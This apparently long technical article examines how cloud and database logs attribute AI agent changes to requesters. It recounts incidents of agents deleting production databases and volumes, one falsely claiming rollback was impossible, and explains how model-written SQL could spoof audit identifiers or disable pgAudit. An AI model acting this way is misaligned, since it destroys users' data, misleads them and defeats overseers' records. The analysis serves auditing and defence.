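Azure's entry can also contain less about the action than AWS's. CloudTrail includes the new machine size in the request parameters. In Microsoft's sample, the field for the request body is empty, so a reader can see that Rob wrote to the firewall rules but not what he wrote. Azure's `correlationId` groups events that belong to one larger operation, but nothing in the schema connects it to a chat message.

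### One person asks, another approves, the managed identity acts

In Microsoft's example for Azure SRE Agent, an engineer requests a configuration fix and a manager approves it, so more people are involved than in Dana's case. *User Roles and Permissions* has a newer version of the example, which adds a third person, called an Author, who has built a custom agent and written the plan for handling such fixes. The last step used to mention only the managed identity, but now reads "using managed identity or on-behalf-of authorization".

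Microsoft's *Agent Identity* confirms that the agent operates on Azure resources under the managed identity it received at creation. Azure fills in the Activity Log's `caller` and `claims` fields from the token, so when the managed identity performs the last step, the entry should list that identity and none of the three people. This is an inference from the two documents, not from a published log entry for an SRE Agent change, but it's hard to see how the engineer's name could appear in the entry when the token doesn't contain it.

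With on-behalf-of access, the entry should name the manager instead, because the credentials are hers. She approved the fix, but the engineer who asked for it is still not named. An investigator who reads only the `caller` field could conclude that the manager made the change by hand. The token's claims should give some sign that she didn't, because they include the ID of the application that obtained the token.

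The manager can let the same fix go ahead by clicking either "Approve action" or "Grant permissions", but her name appears in the Activity Log only if she clicks "Grant permissions". She may not notice this difference.

### More permissions for the agent, fewer names in the log

Azure checks the agent's managed identity first, so a change runs under a person's credentials only when the agent's own account lacks permission to make it. Granting that account more permissions can therefore reduce the number of changes logged under a person's name, but never increase it.

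Suppose the agent makes 40 changes in a month: 25 web server restarts, 10 container app adjustments and 5 database resizes. At the Reader level it can make none of these alone, so all 40 run with an Administrator's credentials, and each log entry names that Administrator. If the company then lets the managed identity restart web servers, only 15 entries name a person. If it moves the agent to the Privileged level and the added roles cover all three kinds of change, none do. Giving the agent more permissions therefore makes the log less useful for finding the people involved, even if no one changes a logging setting.

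This arithmetic holds C fixed, but a Reader-level agent would probably make fewer than 40 changes, since someone with the Administrator role has to be available for each one. The names are also always those of Administrators, because Standard Users like Microsoft's engineer can't lend their credentials. So keeping an agent at the Reader level improves the record of who authorised changes, but not of who asked for them.

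Microsoft's documents give conflicting accounts of Autonomous mode. The permissions page says that an autonomous agent with Reader permissions requests authorisation from an Administrator, whereas the *Security overview* describes Autonomous mode as using the managed identity directly. In both accounts, a change that the managed identity has permission to make is logged without a person's name.

At its Ignite 2026 conference, Microsoft also announced a version of the agent for short debugging sessions, which a developer can start while looking at an app in the Azure Container Apps portal. The agent uses the developer's own Azure identity instead of a separate account, so every call is tied to the requester, but this version is read-only and can only propose fixes. The Activity Log's administrative category covers writes, deletions and other actions, but not reads, so most of what such a session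 does wouldn't appear there. The only lasting record of the session is a transcript that the developer can choose to download.

### Azure SRE Agent's session name in AWS

Azure SRE Agent can also work in other providers' clouds. In April 2026, *Announcing AWS with Azure SRE Agent* (dbandaru, 2026) described connecting it to AWS through a server that gives it access to more than 15,000 AWS operations. Microsoft announced a built-in connection at Ignite. The announcement post, *Azure SRE Agent now natively supports AWS and Google Cloud*, appears on Microsoft's *azure sre agent* tag page and describes what the customer will find in CloudTrail.

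The agent uses its Azure managed identity to assume an AWS role, `SREAgentRole`, with a session name that starts with `AzureSREAgent-`. Microsoft says the name is "stable per agent, not per investigation". If the agent looks into a disk alarm in March, a billing error in May and Dana's database in October, CloudTrail shows the same role and session name for all three. The name distinguishes one SRE agent from another and makes it easy to list everything a given agent has done in AWS. To find out which investigation a call belonged to, a reader has to use the time of the call and whatever the agent product recorded on the Azure side.

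AWS does not require this choice, and it allows session names of up to 64 characters. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* shows that the product already gives each conversation a 36-character GUID, which would fit after the prefix.

Dana's name would drop out in Azure, when the agent starts using its managed identity, and AWS would receive only that identity. AWS says its logs can map a federated session (one that starts from a login outside AWS) back to the outside caller, which here is the managed identity. Google Cloud has the same limit. According to Microsoft, Google Cloud's audit logs can associate activity with the agent's federated identity.

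### Alarms, schedules and agents that call other agents

Sometimes an agent acts without a human request. If an alarm had started the shop's agent and the agent had decided on the same resize, the CloudTrail entry would have the same identity fields as the entry for Dana's request, apart from the times and the key ID. A reader who finds no name in the entry can't tell whether a person requested the change.

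Cloud agents often act without an immediate human request. Microsoft (2026) reports that Azure SRE Agent has processed more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 of its own internal services, and that it resolved up to half of them without human intervention. These are the seller's figures, half is an upper limit, and some incidents, such as false alarms, can be resolved without changing a resource. But if even a small fraction of those resolutions changed a resource, the agent made a great many changes with no immediate requester.

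Such a run still results from people's decisions, though less directly. Someone wrote the alarm rule, someone wrote the instructions for responding to it, and someone decided that the agent needn't ask first. In Microsoft's product, these may all be different people. Authors can write response plans, but without a second role they can't chat with the agent or approve anything. Standard Users can create scheduled tasks, so one of them could write an instruction that the agent carries out every night for a year, even after that person has changed jobs. The agent journal records which response plan applied to an incident and whether the agent was in autonomous or review mode. Its documented fields include the plan's ID, but not its author or its wording at the time of the incident.

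Datadog, a monitoring company with its own agents, records more explicitly whether a user was involved. *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* describes a Datadog audit log in which each agent event has a mode and lists the user, if there was one. The mode is `interactive` if a user was present and approved the action, and `autonomous` if a system trigger started the agent with no user involved. When the user field is blank, the mode therefore helps a reader tell whether nobody requested the action (`autonomous`) or the record is probably faulty (`interactive`). The scheme covers only the agents and action types that Datadog has added so far. The mode also appears only in Datadog's own log, so CloudTrail still records an agent's changes in AWS without it.

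Agents can also pass work to other agents. In Azure SRE Agent, a coordinating agent can hand part of a task to a specialised sub-agent. The journal records these handoffs and the name of the sub-agent that ran each tool. The Activity Log shows only one managed identity for all of them if they share it, and the product's standard set-up suggests that they do. Microsoft generally recommends a system-assigned identity, which belongs to a single resource, if the log has to show which resource carried out an action. SRE Agent instead uses a user-assigned identity, which a customer can attach to several resources. As long as only the agent uses that identity, the log still shows which agent acted. If a team later attaches it to a deployment script, the log may not distinguish the script's changes from the agent's.

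The chain gets longer when one agent calls another that has its own account. The April post describes Azure SRE Agent starting investigations by AWS DevOps Agent, and Microsoft announced at Ignite that its agent can work with agents belonging to other teams. If Dana asks one agent and that agent asks another, a log that accurately recorded the second agent's immediate requester would name the first agent, not Dana.

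Microsoft's sign-in directory, Entra, now has distinct types for agent identities, and Azure SRE Agent received one of its own at Ignite. This should make it easier to tell an agent from an ordinary application in the directory's logs, but it adds no information about who gave the agent its instructions.

### Five questions about a logged change

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes guidance on cloud security, recommends that every meaningful agent action be traceable to the agent's identity, the human or system that initiated it, the authorisation in force at the time, and the environment where it ran. The list is sensible but omits the wording of the request. The table includes it, along with the approver, and shows where to find each item for Dana's agent and for Azure SRE Agent.

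| Question | CloudTrail entry for Dana's request | Activity Log entry for an SRE Agent change | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | No answer | No answer | Chat login records and the conversation; for an unattended run, whoever wrote the task or response plan |
| What did they ask for? | No answer | No answer | The conversation, or the text of the task or response plan |
| Who approved it? | No answer; Dana's agent didn't ask anyone | The Administrator, but only with on-behalf-of access | The agent product's approval record |
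| Which agent acted? | The role, and the session name if the agent's code sets a useful one | The managed identity, if nothing else uses it | The agent journal, including any sub-agent |
| Which call did it make? | The operation and its parameters | The operation and the resource, perhaps without the new values | The agent journal's list of tool calls |

An investigator can answer the last question well from the cloud logs, the fourth reasonably well and the others poorly. Joining those logs to the agent product's records is also difficult. Azure SRE Agent's journal attaches a `CorrelationId` to each event, and Azure's Activity Log has a `correlationId` too, but an investigator may not be able to search one log for a value found in the other. Microsoft describes the journal's version as a short ID for grouping the journal's own entries, while the Activity Log's is usually a GUID that groups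 Azure events, and neither document says that the values match. The fields common to all journal events include the agent's name, the conversation's ID and several trace numbers, but not the user. To trace a tool call to Dana, an investigator would use the conversation ID to look up the conversation itself.

### How many organisations say they can trace agent actions

The Cloud Security Alliance asked organisations about this in two surveys. Companies that sell identity software paid for both, and the headline figures depend a good deal on the wording.

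Strata Identity paid for the earlier survey and helped write the questions, while the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. It ran online in September and October 2025 and drew 285 responses from IT and security professionals. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 28% could reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system across all environments". Strata's article describes the same 28% as able to trace actions to "a human sponsor", which is a narrower claim. Dana's employer, for example, can trace the resize to `OpsAgentRole`, which is a system, so it might reasonably count itself among the 28% without being able to name Dana. On the other hand, a company with excellent records in AWS and poor ones elsewhere would have to answer no, because it can't reliably trace actions "across all environments". The true share that can name the person behind a given cloud change could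 therefore be higher or lower than 28%.

*Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges*, a trade-press report on the survey, adds that 31% could trace an action back to an AI agent afterward. This figure answers the fourth question in the table, not the first.

Aembit, which sells access management for agents and other software, commissioned the later survey. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) gives its best-known result, that 68% of organisations can't clearly tell agent activity from human activity. Baron's full report, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), is more precise. In it, 32% said they could distinguish the two "very clearly", and the 68% is everybody else, so it would include anyone who chose a milder answer such as "somewhat clearly". The question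 also concerns whether a person or an agent acted, not who requested the action. Dana's employer could answer it confidently, because `OpsAgentRole` is obviously not a person.

In a less-noticed result that is more relevant here, 69% of the same survey's respondents agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to "the underlying context or initiator". Only 25% agreed strongly, while 44% agreed somewhat, so the result conflicts less than it first appears to with the survey's other finding that about two-thirds of organisations have a serious attribution problem. The 25% is close to the 28% in the Strata survey, and about a quarter seems a fair estimate of the share of organisations that are confident about tracing. These figures measure only confidence. A stricter test would be to pick ten agent changes at random from the cloud log and count how many of the requesters the organisation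 could name.

Both surveys also cover agents of every kind, including research assistants and coding tools, so the tracing figures aren't specific to agents used for infrastructure or IT operations. In Baron's survey, 41% of organisations used agents for that work.

The answers about accounts are easier to interpret because respondents only had to report their setup. They could choose more than one arrangement. In Baron's results, 43% used shared or generic service accounts for agents, 36% gave an agent a dedicated identity, and 31% had agents acting under a human user's identity. The last arrangement causes a problem that Dana's entry doesn't have. If her agent had used her login, and her login had the necessary permissions, CloudTrail would have named her for the resize she requested and for anything the agent did that she hadn't requested.

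## Writes to production databases through a shared login

CloudTrail recorded the resize that Dana requested, under the agent's role, but it doesn't record SQL that the agent sends directly to the database server. Any record of a change to the data is therefore in the database's own log. The database also has its own users, which don't have to match anyone's AWS account or chat login.

Data changes are also harder to reverse. The shop can move its database back to a smaller machine, but it can't recover an overwritten value unless somebody kept a copy. AI agents have already deleted whole production databases at the software company PocketOS and the coding platform Replit.

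On Tuesday at 10:15, Dana writes to the agent, "About 400 of Sunday's orders have a tax rate of 2% instead of 20%. Please correct them." The shop uses PostgreSQL, a popular open-source database, and the agent runs one statement:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET tax_rate = 20
WHERE order_date = '2026-10-04' AND tax_rate = 2;
```

### From the chat to the database, through a connection pool

1. The agent's server passes Dana's message to the language model, which writes the SQL.
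2. The agent's server hands the SQL to a tool server, a program that holds the database password and runs statements for the agent. A simple tool server accepts only the SQL text, so Dana's user ID stops here.
3. The tool server sends the statement to a connection pool.
4. The pool forwards it over a connection that is already open and logged in as `ops_agent`.
5. PostgreSQL checks that `ops_agent` may update the `orders` table, and changes the rows.

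The pool exists because opening a new connection to PostgreSQL is slow. PgBouncer, a widely used pooling program, keeps some connections open and assigns them to clients as needed. According to PgBouncer's documentation, in transaction mode a client's connection returns to the pool as soon as its transaction finishes. If Ravi asks the agent to cancel a duplicate order at about the same time, his change can run on the same connection a second after Dana's. Both changes then have the same PostgreSQL process ID, because that ID identifies the connection.

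PgBouncer defaults to session mode, in which a client keeps the same database connection until it disconnects. That doesn't help much here because the client is the tool server. If it stays connected all day while serving sixty engineers, all of their requests can still share one database connection.

Pooling also makes the login record less useful. PostgreSQL authenticates `ops_agent` when the pool opens the connection, which may be long before Dana writes her message, and it records the pool's network address.

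### What PostgreSQL logs, and what has to be switched on

With the default settings, PostgreSQL logs nothing about Dana's correction. PostgreSQL's *Error Reporting and Logging* lists `none` as the default for `log_statement`, the setting that controls statement logging, and Microsoft Azure keeps that default in its managed version. PostgreSQL still logs statements that fail, so if the agent had first misspelled a column name, the log would contain the failed attempt but not the successful one that changed 400 orders.

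Setting `log_statement` to `mod` records statements that modify data or table structure, and `all` adds reads. With `mod` and no other change, the entry looks like this:

```
2026-10-06 10:16:03.412 UTC [48213] LOG:  statement: UPDATE orders SET tax_rate = 20 WHERE order_date = '2026-10-04' AND tax_rate = 2;
```

The log line doesn't even show the login, `ops_agent`. By default, each line's prefix contains only the time and the process ID, and an administrator has to add the login, database and application name. (PostgreSQL's CSV and JSON log formats already include them.) An investigator also can't look up which login process 48213 used, because PostgreSQL doesn't log successful connections by default.

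Organisations that need a proper audit trail often add the pgAudit extension, which writes more structured entries to the same log. An administrator has to load it when the server starts, create the extension in the database, and choose which classes of statement to record, since pgAudit also defaults to `none`. With the `write` class and row counting switched on, its entry for Dana's correction would contain:

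```
AUDIT: SESSION,12,1,WRITE,UPDATE,,,UPDATE orders SET tax_rate = 20 WHERE order_date = '2026-10-04' AND tax_rate = 2,<not logged>,400
```

The 12 means this was the session's twelfth statement, and the 400 at the end is the number of rows it changed. An investigator could use the row count, which standard statement logging doesn't provide, to check whether the agent did roughly what Dana asked.

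By default, pgAudit writes `<not logged>` in place of a statement's parameters. Programs often send SQL with placeholders and supply the values separately, so the entry might read `SET tax_rate = $1` and omit the value 20. PostgreSQL's own statement logging includes those values.

pgAudit is better at recording SQL that builds other SQL. Its documentation gives the example of a block of code that joins two pieces of text to make the table name `important_table`. The standard log contains the pieces, so a search for the full name finds nothing, whereas pgAudit adds an entry for the resulting `CREATE TABLE` with the name in full. An agent that writes its own SQL could easily produce such a block without any attempt to hide something.

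Neither log lists the 400 orders or their old values. The entry contains the condition that selected them, but after the update no order from Sunday has a tax rate of 2, and the corrected orders look the same as those that always had 20. To list them, the shop would need a backup from before the change or a history table, which the database can fill automatically with the old version of each row.

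PostgreSQL exempts superuser accounts from permission checks. A superuser can change pgAudit's settings, and pgAudit's documentation warns that the extension can't reliably audit superusers. An agent with a superuser login could therefore switch off the record of its own statements. In Google Cloud's managed PostgreSQL, database users created through the console or command-line tool can also modify audit settings, but those created with the SQL command `CREATE ROLE` can't, according to Google Cloud's *Audit for PostgreSQL using pgAudit*. A platform team that creates the agent's login in the console may give it this ability without noticing.

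Auditing everything can produce an enormous log and slow the database down. The shop could limit pgAudit to statements that touch the `orders` table, but this narrower auditing doesn't cover `TRUNCATE`, which empties a table.

### Data-access logs on AWS and Google Cloud

Google Cloud puts pgAudit's entries in its Data Access logs. These are off by default for every service except BigQuery, its data-analysis service, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*. Customers can't turn off the Admin Activity logs, but those cover administrative changes such as resizing a database. Getting Dana's statement into the provider's log takes four steps: setting a flag, which restarts the database; creating the extension; choosing which classes of statement to log; and enabling Data Access logs.

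The `user` field in Google's sample entry, which has the value `alice`, records the database login, so for Dana's correction it would contain `ops_agent` rather than Dana's name. Google also lets customers mask literal values to keep personal data out of the log, but this would replace the tax rates and the date with placeholders. The logging system takes in 4 MB per second, and Google warns that some entries may be lost if they arrive faster than that and fill the disk.

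On AWS, an agent can send SQL to Aurora, an AWS database service, through the RDS Data API. CloudTrail can record these calls, but for current Aurora PostgreSQL databases they count as data events, which cost extra and which trails don't log by default, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. CloudTrail's built-in event history doesn't record data events either, AWS notes, so a customer who turns on data event logging after an incident can't use CloudTrail to see the earlier calls.

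When a customer enables them, the entry contains the caller's AWS identity and the database cluster, but AWS replaces the SQL, the database name and the schema with asterisks. An investigator could see in CloudTrail that `OpsAgentRole` ran a statement at 10:16, but would need the database's log to see the statement itself.

| Log or setting | Default | What it could show about Dana's correction |
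|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail management events | On | Nothing, unless the agent also changes the database server |
| CloudTrail data events for the RDS Data API | Off | The agent's role and the cluster, without the SQL |
| Google Cloud Admin Activity logs | Always on | Nothing |
| Google Cloud Data Access logs | Off, except for BigQuery | pgAudit's entry, if pgAudit is also on |
| PostgreSQL `log_statement` | `none` | The SQL |
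| PostgreSQL `log_connections` | Off | When the pool logged in, and as which user |
| pgAudit `pgaudit.log` | `none` | The SQL and its type, with the row count as an option |

### A shared login, a task identifier or a login per person

Suppose the platform team turns on statement logging and adds the login, database and application name to each line. If everyone's requests go through one login, Dana's correction appears as follows, with the end of the SQL cut here for length:

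```
2026-10-06 10:16:03.412 UTC [48213] ops_agent@shop/tool-server LOG:  statement: UPDATE orders SET tax_rate = 20 ...
```

This log line shows that a program with the `ops_agent` credentials ran the statement. Anyone who has copied the password can produce an identical line, and so can another agent if the team reuses the login. A shared login takes little upkeep, since the team manages one password and one small connection pool.

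Cockroach Labs' *Why Your AI Agent Has an Identity Problem* (2026) describes a team whose customer-support agent ran for three months on a service account that could read the entire customer database. When the security team noticed, the logs showed what the account had done but not which records the agent had accessed. Cockroach Labs sells databases and doesn't name the team, so this is an anecdote, though the mechanism is the same as in Dana's log line.

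A cheap improvement is for the tool server to put a task identifier in the application name before it runs each statement:

```
2026-10-06 10:16:03.412 UTC [48213] ops_agent@shop/task-7f3a91 LOG:  statement: UPDATE orders SET tax_rate = 20 ...
```

If the agent journal records the same identifier, an investigator can look up `task-7f3a91` and find Dana, her message and everything the agent read before it wrote the SQL. Ravi's cancellation gets a different identifier even if it uses the same connection. A standard build of PostgreSQL allows up to 63 characters in the application name, which is enough for most identifiers. PgBouncer tracks each client's application name and restores it when that client gets a connection.

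But the application name is free text, and PostgreSQL doesn't check it. Any program with the agent's password can set it to the identifier of Dana's task. If the tool server runs whatever SQL the language model writes, the model can do the same with `SET application_name`. With `log_statement` set to `mod`, PostgreSQL wouldn't log that command. Blocking `SET` wouldn't be enough, because the `set_config` function does the same thing from inside an ordinary `SELECT`. The identifier is reliable only if the tool server sets it and the model can't change it, for example because the tool server offers a fixed list of operations instead of free SQL.

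A team that keeps a history table might store the identifier in a custom setting, such as `shop.task_id`, so that the database can copy it next to the old values. This is risky with transaction pooling. PgBouncer tracks changes made with `SET` only for parameters that PostgreSQL reports to clients, which custom settings normally aren't. Dana's identifier could stay on the connection and be recorded with Ravi's change, which is worse than recording no identifier. `SET LOCAL` avoids this because it lasts only until the transaction ends.

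Another option is to put the identifier in a comment inside the SQL, so that it is sent with the statement. This is slower. PgBouncer can reuse a prepared query when several clients send exactly the same text, but a different comment for each task prevents reuse across tasks.

With a database login for each person, the line becomes:

```
2026-10-06 10:16:03.412 UTC [50877] dana@shop/task-7f3a91 LOG:  statement: UPDATE orders SET tax_rate = 20 ...
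```

PostgreSQL has now checked a credential for `dana`, and the model can't change that part of the line with a `SET` command. PostgreSQL also applies Dana's own permissions, so if she isn't allowed to edit orders, it refuses the update. Of these arrangements, only this one both records her name and limits the access she can gain through the agent. The task identifier is still worth keeping, because her login doesn't show what she asked for or whether the agent did something else.

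How reliable the name is depends on who holds the credential. If the tool server stores passwords for all sixty engineers, it can log in as any of them, and so can anyone who breaks into it. The pool also has to check logins correctly. PgBouncer's changelog lists a flaw in versions 1.17.0 to 1.26.0 that let someone who knew one user's password log in as another user, including a superuser, under a common login method called SCRAM. Ravi could have used it to produce a line with Dana's name in it. Version 1.26.1, released on 14 October 2026, fixed the flaw.

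Personal logins also make connection pooling less useful. PgBouncer keeps a separate pool for each user and database, with a default limit of 20 connections per pool. Replacing one shared login with sixty personal ones therefore raises the maximum for one database from 20 connections to 1,200, while PostgreSQL accepts only 100 by default. The shop would rarely come near 1,200, because most engineers are idle at any moment, and it can set a lower cap. Still, an engineer who asks for one correction a day will usually have to wait for a new connection to open.

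The tool server can keep the shared connection and run `SET ROLE dana` first. PostgreSQL then applies Dana's permissions, but the log line still shows `ops_agent` as the login, and SQL written by the model could switch back with `RESET ROLE`.

For many teams, a dedicated login for the agent plus a task identifier that the model can't alter probably gives the most benefit for the effort. Personal logins are worth the extra effort when the database also needs to enforce what each person may do.

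### Short-lived logins tied to a cloud identity

Cloud providers can replace the database password with a token that expires. On AWS, a program uses its AWS credentials to sign a login request, and the database accepts the signed text instead of a password for 15 minutes. An AWS policy determines which database users the program's role may log in as. Google Cloud and Azure offer similar logins using their own access tokens.

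This removes the password that somebody could copy from the tool server's configuration file. It also makes the log line better evidence, because an entry for `ops_agent` now comes from a program that held credentials for a role allowed to use that login. The company can withdraw the role's permission in one place, which blocks new logins but doesn't close the pool's open connections.

However, if `OpsAgentRole` obtains the login, the log line for Dana's correction is the same as it was with a shared password. AWS checks the role, and the role maps to `ops_agent`, so the line doesn't mention Dana. CloudTrail doesn't identify her either, because the program computes the signature itself and makes no call to AWS that CloudTrail could record. The log would show `dana` only if the tool server had credentials issued for her, for instance by passing her identity along in a token, and the database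 had a user for her.

Cockroach Labs recommends giving each agent session a separate, short-lived identity, issued by a token service and limited to the current task. In PostgreSQL, this could be a temporary database user called `task_7f3a91`. The username would identify the task, as the application name does, but the model couldn't overwrite it. PgBouncer would also create a new connection pool for every task, and until version 1.26.0 added a setting to clear out unused pools, their number could grow without limit. The token service's records would include Dana's name if the service had been set up to record who started the task.

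## Damage done by agents without an attacker

The best-documented cases of agents destroying production systems mostly involve coding agents, which write and run code for a developer, usually with the developer's own access. These cases are still relevant to operations agents because in each one a language model chose commands for an account that could delete a live system. A separate login for each task would help an investigator find out who asked for a change, but finding that out wasn't the problem in these cases.

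### PocketOS and the token for custom domains

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It found the Railway token it needed in a file unrelated to the task and sent a single request calling `volumeDelete`. The volume held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and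 also erased the volume's backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's power could have been limited. Crane says he created it to add and remove custom domains, that nothing warned him it could delete volumes, and that every Railway token has full power. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and even one environment within it, but that this token covered the whole account, the broadest scope. He concedes that the set-up process didn't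 make the right choice obvious.

They may both be partly right. The scopes Abdelwahab describes for ordinary tokens limit where a token works, but apparently not which actions it can take there. Custom domains usually belong to production, so a token limited to the production environment could probably still have deleted the production volume.

Another Railway customer had deleted production data with the same call eleven days earlier. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), the customer describes trying to fix a conflict between two volumes and deleting the wrong one. The post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee answered in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that `volumeDelete` was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made in Railway's dashboard. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the window to deletions made through its API.

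Reports conflict on how much data PocketOS recovered. Abdelwahab says Railway recovered the database and the customer has all its data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says the data was restored "apparently in full" and reproduces a 27 April message from Crane confirming the recovery. But The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* says a three-month gap remained after Railway restored the data from its disaster backups. Crane and Railway had first-hand knowledge, so a full or nearly full recovery seems more likely, though Crane's message doesn't say that everything came back. PocketOS did have a three-month gap while it ran on the old backup, and later reports may have repeated that.

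### What the agents wrote afterwards

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands the user hadn't requested. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as evidence of what went wrong.

A model generated the reply after the event, in answer to a question. Some of it is easy to check. Crane says the rules it cites are consistent with Cursor's documentation and his own project's rules, and Railway confirms the call. The claim that the agent "guessed" is harder to check, because a model asked to explain a disaster can write a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what produced the command. A journal the agent wrote at the time would be better evidence, since it would show, for example, whether the agent had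 looked up which environment the volume belonged to.

An agent's statements can mislead the person trying to recover from the damage it caused, as a case from July 2025 shows. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an agent from Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a live database during a code freeze (a period when nobody is supposed to change the system). The customer, software investor Jason Lemkin, was building an app with the agent and posting about it as he went. The database held records on roughly 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

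The agent could reach the live data because Replit's product didn't yet separate development and production databases. The agent apologised for a "catastrophic failure" and told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back. He tried anyway, and the rollback worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced automatic separation of development and production databases.

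### The Kiro outage and whose error it was

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had caused a 13-hour outage at AWS the previous December. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track AWS spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, and Amazon never released its internal report. The exact wording of the engineer's request is therefore not public.

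Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same thing. It said no customers had inquired about the interruption. As GeekWire noted, the original article already included Amazon's main defence, and Amazon also sells agents of this kind to its customers. The Decoder reports that Amazon had told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off on a change, but had its operator's permissions.

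These versions of events are mostly compatible. The misconfigured role explains why AWS accepted the deletion, but not why the agent attempted it. Amazon is right that an engineer with that role could have deleted the environment by hand, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have tried to repair a live service that way. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the public statements give no error rates.

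Amazon's statements about a second incident are harder to reconcile. In the Financial Times text, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, the company says "both instances" were user error and that the second didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service. In its later reply, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the second incident stayed inside Amazon, but someone who read only the later one might conclude that there was no second incident.

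If Kiro was using the engineer's own role session, CloudTrail would have recorded the deletion under the engineer's name, even though the agent chose to make it. Amazon evidently knew which engineer was involved, so a missing name doesn't explain the outage. Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

### Two commands with unexpected reach

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes a case on AWS. Alexey Grigorev asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new website on the infrastructure of an existing one, DataTalks.Club. Claude had advised against sharing the infrastructure, but Grigorev didn't want the cost and trouble of two set-ups. The case involved Terraform, a standard tool that creates and removes cloud resources to match a written description, relying on a state file that lists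 what already exists.

Grigorev forgot to supply the state file, so the agent created duplicates of resources that already existed. He stopped it halfway, told it to identify the duplicates, and then uploaded the file. He expected the agent to finish removing the duplicates first, but it followed the state file and ran Terraform's `destroy` command, which removed both sites, a database with two and a half years of records, and the snapshots he was counting on as backups. AWS support helped him restore the data in about a day. He no longer lets the agent run Terraform commands, and he reviews its plans and runs any destructive step himself.

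In the July 2026 case, a developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's production database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure without supervision. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), the agent ran a command that looked much less dangerous, `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of a database's structure.

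The command can use a "shadow database", a disposable copy that the Prisma tool empties and rebuilds to work out the effect of earlier changes. The agent gave the command the address of the production database instead. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated list of changes. That list didn't include the tables for blog posts and access keys, so those two disappeared. The site lost its user records, reviews, nearly 130 entries about software tools, and other content.

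The developer learned of this from the agent. After routine progress reports, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and then that it had destroyed the database. The developer hadn't asked for an explanation, and could confirm the loss by looking at the tables. The message was a useful warning even though it was generated text.

The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other copies. The evidence is thin because it rests on the developer's own Reddit post. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) lists that post and two later write-ups, and dates the event to 28 July. One write-up puts it in early August, which can't be right, because Antipov had covered it by 30 July.

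### Whether a missing name made a difference

For each case, the table lists a limit that could have prevented the loss. It also shows what effect, if any, a missing link to the requester had. The limits are judgements based on the published accounts, and nobody has tested them.

| Case | Credential | What could have prevented the loss | Effect of a missing link |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A Railway token for the whole account | A token that couldn't delete volumes | None; Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes |
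| Replit | The agent's built-in access to the live database | A separate development database | None; Lemkin was using the agent himself |
| Kiro | The engineer's permissions | A narrower role, or a second person's approval | None that anyone has reported; the unpublished instruction leaves the argument over blame open |
| Grigorev | His AWS access, through Terraform | Deletion protection on the database | None; he gave the instructions |
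| Opus 5 and Prisma | The production database's address and login | Access only to a test database | None; the agent reported the loss to the person who had started it |

Excess permission explains these losses better than lost attribution does. The agents had more permission than their tasks required, but mostly no more than the people using them had. Crane's token came from his own account, Grigorev could have run `destroy` himself, and Kiro had its operator's permissions. In the earlier notation, A − U was empty or close to it, so a rule limiting each agent to its requester's permissions would have made little difference.

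Attribution was also least likely to matter in these cases, because each involved one person working with one agent. In four of the five, that person described the damage in public. An incident is much less likely to become a well-documented agent failure if the organisation can't tell who started the agent, or even that an agent was responsible.

Attribution could matter more at Dana's employer, where sixty engineers and several alarms can start the same agent. If the orders table disappeared overnight, the person who started the agent might be asleep. A responder would need to know which conversation or alarm led to the loss, partly to find out whether the agent was still carrying out the same plan.

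### How Cyera arrived at 188 cases

For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the data-security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public incident records from September 2023 to May 2026. They verified 344 as relevant to businesses and report that in 188 of those, an autonomous AI system harmed a company's production systems without an attacker.

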